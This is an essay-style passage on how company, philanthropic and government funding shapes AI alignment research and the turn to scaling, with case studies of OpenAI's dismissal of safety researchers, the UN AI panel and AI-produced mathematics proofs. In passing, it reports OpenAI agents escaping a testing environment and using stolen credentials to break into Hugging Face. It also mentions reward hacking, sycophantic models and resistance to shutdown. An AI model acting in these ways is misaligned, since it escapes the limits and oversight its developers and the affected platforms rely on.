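The core ideas of alignment research are older than DeepMind (founded in 2010), OpenAI (2015) and Anthropic (2021). By 2001, Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing about how to make a superhuman AI friendly. In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a machine that turns the Earth into paper clip factories because making paper clips is its only goal. Bostrom's machine is a single general system optimising for one thing, so alignment researchers did not need to get that picture from companies. Smart and colleagues themselves trace the picture to economic theory, and note that idealised rational agents have been central to AI for decades.

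These writers also influenced the companies. Sam Altman recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in the year he helped found OpenAI, and Anthropic's founders made safety a central part of its mission. Strauss and colleagues say that concern about existential risk spread through company research and eventually reached universities through centres such as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. That order is doubtful, because Bostrom ran an institute at Oxford from 2005 and the Berkeley centre opened within a year of OpenAI's founding.

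Companies probably had more influence over which of the inherited worries became research projects. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper written mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, set out five technical problems. Roytburg and Miller connect "negative side effects" with Bostrom's paper clips, and "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, with Yudkowsky's fear of deceptive machines. Researchers could study both problems in small experiments, which they could not do with the question of whether anyone should build such machines.

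Yudkowsky now argues that any superintelligence built with current methods would be uncontrollable and would cause human extinction. Alignment research therefore did not inherit from him the assumption that companies will build AGI, which suits the companies better than it suits him. But researchers who would prefer a ban may reluctantly make that assumption and work on alignment because they doubt that governments will impose one.

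The focus on models before release comes partly from the interests of companies, which can study a model in the laboratory without revealing how their products affect customers. It also comes from Bostrom's worry that a powerful enough system might stop people from switching it off after its release. Recent events give the focus some support, because they involved harm during a test rather than during customer use. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents escaped from a testing environment that July and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

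Some of the better evidence of commercial influence comes from changes over time. According to Strauss and colleagues, OpenAI's early research included evaluations of deployed models, but the company later focused on existential risks and profitable applications. Its commercial position changed enormously over that period, while the philosophical arguments stayed much the same. OpenAI may have continued the earlier work without publishing it, though.

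### Who pays for alignment research

Outside the companies, much of the money for alignment research has come from philanthropists. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* describes one of the main funders, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), which is funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy also backs AI journalism, and an organisation it helped create has paid for AI advisers in the US Senate.

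Philanthropic and company money are hard to separate completely. Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. According to a Guardian disclosure quoted in BizPac Review's *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar* (2026), the Omidyar Network, set up by eBay's founder, announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares. The network also helped pay for Strauss and colleagues' study, which criticises Anthropic by name. The network's shareholding evidently did not prevent that criticism, though outsiders don't know which other proposals it turned down.

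A foundation that fears superintelligence will tend to fund researchers who already share that fear, much as companies in industrial selection fund researchers whose work already suits them. These funding choices could narrow alignment research even without industry influence. The foundation's interests still differ from a company's, because it loses nothing when a study shows that a product is dangerous, unless it or its donors own part of the company that makes the product.

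Governments also pay for alignment research, including through the £15 million Alignment Project at the UK's AI Security Institute, which Smart and colleagues mention. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, notes that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sits on the project's advisory board, leads research that it funds, and chaired a government-commissioned report on AI safety. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed, but finds no sign that anyone reviews their combined effect. Such an arrangement could give one scientist's view of AI risk more influence even if no company benefits.

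Nobody appears to have sorted alignment research by funder. Strauss and colleagues sorted papers by employer, and Roytburg and Miller sorted them by topic, so neither study can separate a company's influence from a foundation's.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

The independence of researchers inside companies depends partly on what they can say without losing their jobs. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, raised this question when it became public on 1 October 2026. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what they had shared.

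The researchers denied mishandling information in an open letter a week later, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). Korbak wrote that the stated reason for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI models can still be monitored, and the letter says he removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The letter warns that the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak.

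Outsiders can't judge who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. OpenAI may have been enforcing an ordinary confidentiality rule, but the company still decides what its safety staff may tell an outside evaluator, and staff who misjudge the limits risk dismissal. That restricts their independence, but neither side suggests that OpenAI objected to the researchers' conception of intelligence or alignment. Ensuring that models can still be monitored is the kind of technical problem that critics say companies favour.

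### The UN panel

Company assumptions could also reach governments through scientific advisers. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as its co-chairs. AFP's *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel* (2026) lists a research director at Google DeepMind and a Microsoft scientist among the other members.

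In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, a Byline Times investigation by Nafeez Ahmed, reported that the UN's scientific panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. According to Byline Times, the UN then acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The Omidyar Network, which holds Anthropic shares, fits the description of such a donor. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) had already named the panel's funders as the Omidyar Network Fund and the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain. It criticised the panel for not publishing the amounts, the conditions or its members' interests, but stressed that these gaps were not evidence of capture. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes part of the problem to governments, which set up the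 panel without saying how it would adopt its rules. The UN's climate panel, by contrast, has a body of member states that decides such rules, including those on conflicts of interest.

Tucker and colleagues also ask why the panel's first report gives more attention to frontier AI and catastrophic risk than to the harms of existing systems. They observe that this emphasis matches the research of some prominent members, which could explain it without any influence from donors. Companies can shape the report more directly through the evidence it uses. The report warns that developers often assess the safety of their own systems, yet its claims about what AI can do rely heavily on benchmark scores and forecasts from developers and people close to them.

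Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI omits the people who develop and train models. He finds the same tendency in a series of official definitions since 2019. His complaint is close to Gebru and Torres's point about accountability, since a definition that omits designers makes AI seem to cause harm by itself. But as Salvaggio acknowledges, the panel's report also states that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment, so the panel still held designers responsible despite its definition. His article and the one by Tucker and colleagues both appeared in Tech Policy Press, which has itself received Omidyar money.

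### Why safety researchers need the companies

Defenders of safety research at companies reply that useful work requires access to frontier models. Ahmed and colleagues, though critical of companies' record, note that some faults, such as toxic language, may become noticeable only in larger models, and that developers can spot risks that outsiders cannot see. Chesterman and Loy describe how universities are finding it harder to examine or contest private systems. An alignment researcher who refused all help from companies would be more independent but might learn little about the newest models.

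Company staff also publish findings that embarrass their employers. Anthropic's researchers have written about models that flatter users or exploit flaws in their training, and the company has reported that people used its models for recruitment fraud, malware and political bot networks. OpenAI itself revealed the Hugging Face incident. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* has six authors, three of whom work at Google or Google DeepMind. Some criticism is therefore published, but because companies control publication, we can't tell from these examples how much goes unpublished.

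Research that embarrasses a company can still fit its plans. If researchers show that a model flatters people, the obvious remedy is to train a better model, but a finding that the company should not offer romantic chatbots to teenagers would threaten a product. Strauss and colleagues found no papers from companies or universities on addiction to AI systems or relationships with them, although families had already sued a chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

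Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders records of how deployed systems behave so they can study such problems. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Companies would receive some legal protection in return, as banks do when they report suspicious transactions. Wider access would also help test whether alignment research takes its framing from companies. If academics with the same data as company researchers still chose the same problems, dependence on companies for access would be a less convincing explanation for their choice.

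## Whether scaling won on merit or on money

The main rival to explanations based on money is that deep learning and scaling produced better systems than other approaches did. If so, companies had good reason to fund them, and even researchers who needed nothing from a company would have adopted them.

### The case for merit

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known version of this case in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson". Over 70 years of research, Sutton saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helped at first. Progress then slowed, and a more general method overtook theirs by using far more computation to search or learn. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion in 1997 largely by searching huge numbers of positions, which disappointed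 researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess.

Sutton chose the examples, did not count cases that went the other way, and worked for DeepMind as well as a university at the time. But company sponsorship can't explain all the examples, because the US government organised and paid for the speech contests in which statistical models beat hand-written rules.

Sutton's essay also supports today's systems less than people often assume. It recommended methods that improve with computation, and large language models are only one candidate. In a 2025 interview, he argued that they are not the way forward because they learn by imitating what people write rather than from the results of their own actions.

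Nguyen explains why deep learning in particular pulled ahead. Symbolic programs broke down outside carefully restricted settings. Enlarging the statistical models that came next did not reliably help, because a more complex model tended to fit the quirks of its training data. Deep networks kept improving as they grew, and researchers found "scaling laws" that describe the improvement. In a version that Jared Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020, a language model's error falls roughly as

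error ∝ computation^(−0.05)

so ten times as much computation cuts the error by about 11%. A laboratory can therefore estimate how well a huge model will predict text before paying to train it.

The predictability of scaling makes it hard to separate merit from money. An investor deciding whether to spend $100 million will prefer a method with a reliable forecast to one that might do much better or fail completely. Predictability is a real advantage, but it is stronger evidence about the risk of an investment than about the nature of intelligence.

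### Which came first, the results or the money?

The order of events around 2012 suggests that scaling won on merit. A University of Toronto team won the ImageNet contest with AlexNet in autumn 2012. Google bought the team's small company in 2013, Facebook hired Yann LeCun to start an AI laboratory that December, and Google bought DeepMind the following month. These deals came too late to have caused AlexNet's victory. Companies had already begun to try neural networks, as Google did with its cat recogniser, but they spent heavily only afterwards. Klinger and colleagues describe the same order, with large investments following once suitable hardware had made neural networks practical.

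Much of the money for language models came before the evidence. Google's researchers designed the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, after Microsoft had invested $1 billion. Smaller models had given encouraging results, and Nadella's testimony suggests that Microsoft judged the approach on its merits. But finding out what a model of that size could do required a very rich sponsor, and no sponsor paid for a comparable test of a symbolic system.

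### The results of 2026

The approach has since succeeded in mathematics, where many researchers doubted that it could reason well enough. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports results on ten long-standing problems, including a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture and a proof that non-sofic groups exist. The model found the arguments with about $2,000 of computation in total, then wrote each in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used an Anthropic model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture.

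In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem and checked the proof in Lean. The problem concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven with a $1 million prize. Willison calculated that the text the agents generated across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at public prices, with Navier–Stokes accounting for 43%, or about $6.5 million.

A month later OpenAI released work on 372 more problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company had fully solved 63% of these and solved special cases of another 27%. Each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on about 9%. It withdrew three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

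Systems of this kind can do original mathematics, but it is less clear whether scaling alone deserves the credit. Quanta Magazine reports that the Navier–Stokes work relied heavily on an unusual strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed. According to Kaplan, better algorithms have contributed more to recent progress than extra computation has. Lean is a symbolic system, although in OpenAI's ten results it checked arguments that the neural network had already found.

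### Path dependence

An approach can deserve its early lead and still attract too much of a field's effort. Economists use the term path dependence when early events, including accidents, determine which option people invest in, and the investment then makes that option hard to leave. In machine learning, Fishman and Hancox-Li point to investments in software written for neural networks, skills researchers have spent years refining, and a huge literature. Someone building a different kind of system to recognise photographs has to work without most of this.

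Acemoglu (2011), in *Diversity and Technological Progress*, shows how sensible individual choices can produce the same result. A scientist divides one unit of time between a technology that people use now and an alternative that they might switch to later. If the scientist spends a share x of the time on the current technology, the expected reward is

h(x) [1 + (1 − p)(1 − v)] (1 + λ) + h(1 − x) p (1 − v) (1 + λ)

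Here h is the chance of making an improvement, which rises with time spent but at a diminishing rate. An improvement raises a technology's quality from 1 to 1 + λ. p is the chance that people switch to the alternative in the next period, and v is the chance that another scientist has improved on the work by then, in which case the original scientist earns nothing more from it.

An improvement to the current technology pays immediately, while an improvement to the alternative pays only if people switch to the alternative before someone overtakes that improvement. Society benefits either way, because later scientists build on the earlier work. The table uses invented values, with h equal to the square root of time spent, p equal to 50% and λ equal to 0.5.

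| Chance that someone overtakes the work (v) | Time the scientist gives the alternative | Time that would be best for society |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 4% | 13% |
| 80% | 1% | 14% |
| 100% | 0% | 16% |

When no scientist's work is overtaken by another's, the scientist does what is best for everyone. The faster a field moves, and AI moves very fast, the more the scientist neglects the alternative and the more valuable work on it would have been. Kortum's *Comment on "Diversity and Technological Progress"* gives the example of electric cars, which few firms had reason to improve before a mass market existed.

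This argument also applies outside companies, since an academic who wants citations soon has much the same incentive as a firm that wants sales, though pressure from investors may strengthen the firm's incentive. Acemoglu's partial remedy is a varied group of researchers, some of whom will work on the alternative because they enjoy it, are good at it or expect a switch to it. If companies hire mainly people who share their expectations, that variety has to be maintained outside them.

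The argument also depends on p, the chance of a switch. If v is 80%, lowering p from 50% to 5% reduces the best share for society from 14% to about 0.1%. A firm believer in scaling could therefore accept the whole model and conclude that the field already spends too much on alternatives. Nobody knows what p is for symbolic AI or for robots that learn through their bodies.

Hindsight doesn't settle the matter, as Acemoglu notes. Even if more diverse research would have produced better results on several past occasions, it might not have been the better choice at the time. This caveat applies both to critics who cite the long neglect of neural networks and to enthusiasts who cite the success of scaling.

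### What success can't show

The achievements of 2026 show that scaled-up neural networks are very good, but they can't show that the alternatives were worse, because only one side received the money. Suppose one approach receives $10 billion and solves 90% of a set of problems, while another receives $10 million and solves 40%. With $10 billion, the second might have solved 95%, or only 45%. Fishman and Hancox-Li conclude that the only way to find out is to invest similar time and effort in the alternatives.

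In two small examples, part of what looked like merit was investment. Transformers had overtaken an older network design in image recognition, but the older design became competitive again on large image collections once researchers gave it some of the same engineering improvements. In metric learning, which trains systems to judge how similar two things are, a decade of apparent progress mostly vanished after researchers allowed for the extra computation that newer methods had used. But both comparisons were between fairly similar methods, so they provide little evidence about radically different ones.

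Defenders of scaling can reply that neural networks won in 2012 with two graphics cards and little support, so another good idea should be able to do the same. This argument is persuasive only for ideas that show their worth in small experiments. Defenders can add that symbolic AI had its chance in the 1980s, when companies invested heavily in expert systems. That is strong evidence against expert systems, but weaker evidence against newer combinations of symbols and learning.

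### Companies built on other ideas

Industry funds more than one conception of intelligence. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which develops "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change and use those predictions to plan. The company, which raised about $1 billion in early 2026, is based on LeCun's long-standing view that intelligence requires planning and an understanding of the physical world. Meta had already funded his research on the idea for years.

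David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, has founded Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised a similar sum. Silver wants systems to learn by trial and error from their own experience instead of from human writing. This differs from training on text more in method than in its conception of intelligence. In the 2021 paper "Reward is enough", Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that maximising reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence, a position close to Legg and Hutter's.

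Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes for progress on Chollet's puzzles. The contest limits the computing power that entrants can use, so they can't win simply by spending more. This limit suits a conception of intelligence as efficient learning.

These examples show that companies and investors fund more than one conception of intelligence, but they may still strongly favour one. The two start-ups raised about $2 billion between them, to spend over several years, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022 alone. LeCun and Silver were already famous for work at large companies, and a little-known academic with the same ideas would probably not have raised $1 billion. Both start-ups also use neural networks, so they benefit from much of the software and hardware built for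 the mainstream approach.

### Mathematics as a test case

AI companies have a particular interest in mathematics. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes the industry's bet that automating proofs is key to more general reasoning. Famous unsolved problems are attractive benchmarks for this because the answers can't have been in the training data and everyone understands what a solution means.

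Many mathematicians object. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can now solve major problems in many areas, but object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good measure of understanding because it usually required new ideas, which others would then discuss, simplify and eventually teach to students. The medallists fear that if companies mass-produce solutions in a hurry, mathematicians will get the answers without the ideas.

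The 166-page Navier–Stokes proof shows what they mean. James Maynard, one of the 25, told NPR that it had been very hard to extract any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026). The declaration had more than 7,200 signatures within five days. Terence Tao's support was notable because he had long been optimistic about AI and had appeared in an OpenAI promotional video a few months earlier (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*).

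OpenAI says it tests models on open problems as part of development and wants mathematicians to put the results in context and build on them. Some already have, and the company lists five papers that followed from its model's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős. It is also giving 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best models. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone but raised questions about credit and access to research tools.

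Others dispute the medallists' reasoning. Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) includes a reply by Nguyen of Google DeepMind, who argues that standards of understanding have always changed. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully digested, and no individual can absorb the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but points out that universities have for decades judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish, so they have little basis for objecting when machines are used to produce more.

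The dispute grew after OpenAI's October release. 吕 (2026) reports in *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* that an advisory group on mathematics and AI had told companies a week earlier not to test hard problems on models that outsiders can't use. The group also wanted companies to disclose their prompts, costs and failures. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, but Leech and colleagues found prompts for only ten of the proofs. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) called the release "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

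According to 澎湃新闻's *25位菲尔兹奖得主联名愤怒，OpenAI退出赞助*, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who was working on Navier–Stokes with Alpöge, said that OpenAI had offered first authorship and plenty of computing power on the condition that Buckmaster leave Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, off the paper. Buckmaster refused. Sébastien Bubeck, who led OpenAI's project, denied making threats and said the offers were meant to help. OpenAI later withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at the California Institute of Technology that mathematicians had warned could harm their field.

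Mathematicians could say publicly that a company's test was not their goal because they have long had their own journals, prizes and idea of progress. AI researchers are in a weaker position to do this because they adopted benchmark scores as their standard decades ago and never agreed on what the scores measured. But the medallists were defending a view about the purpose of mathematics, not about intelligence, so someone could sign their declaration and still believe that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof is highly intelligent.

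### What would show cause and effect

Testing whether company money changes how researchers conceive of intelligence would require comparing researchers who differ in little besides their funding. The comparison should record their views as well as their research topics, since people often work on approaches they doubt.

A sudden change in funding offers one way to estimate how money affects researchers' views on scaling. Suppose a company cancels all its university grants for reasons unrelated to the research. Among researchers who lose grants, the share who think scaling will lead to intelligence falls from 60% to 45%. Among similar researchers who never had grants, it falls from 50% to 48%. The first group would probably have had the same 2-point fall anyway, so the estimated effect of losing the money is a fall of 13 percentage points. The estimate is valid only if the two groups would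 otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Economists have used sudden or arbitrary changes in funding to study other sciences. Slides from the NBER, a US economics research organisation, list several examples, including Kyle Myers's 2020 paper "The Elasticity of Science". That paper used targeted grants from the US National Institutes of Health and found that it takes a great deal of money to make scientists shift their research even slightly. If AI researchers are similar, an ordinary company grant probably changes few people's research, and companies have more influence by choosing whom to support.

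Random allocation would be more convincing. A public computing programme with more good applicants than it can support could choose among them by lottery, then survey the winners and losers a few years later. It would need about 385 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 40% in the share who hold a given view, or about 90 in each for a change from 50% to 30%. The lottery would measure the effect of compute but not of a company's involvement, unless a company allocated its own compute by lottery too.

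Researchers could also answer the same questions before and after a change of sponsor. Those who choose to move may have already changed their minds, so the best cases are those who had to. When Meta cut about 600 AI jobs in October 2025, for example, many researchers needed new employers. But managers chose whose jobs to cut, and may have kept the people whose views suited the company.

Existing studies of AI only partly address whether scaling won on merit or on money. Miserocchi et al. and Akcigit et al. followed researchers who moved to companies, but those researchers had chosen to move, and neither team recorded the researchers' views on intelligence.

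Outside AI, the closest study is probably "Cutting the Innovation Engine" (2023) by Tania Babina and colleagues, which followed US university researchers whose fields suffered sharp drops in federal funding. Private money partly replaced the lost funding, and the researchers published less and produced more patents, a larger share of which belonged to companies. A change of sponsor can evidently change what academics produce, though Babina and colleagues did not examine whether it also affected the researchers' beliefs.
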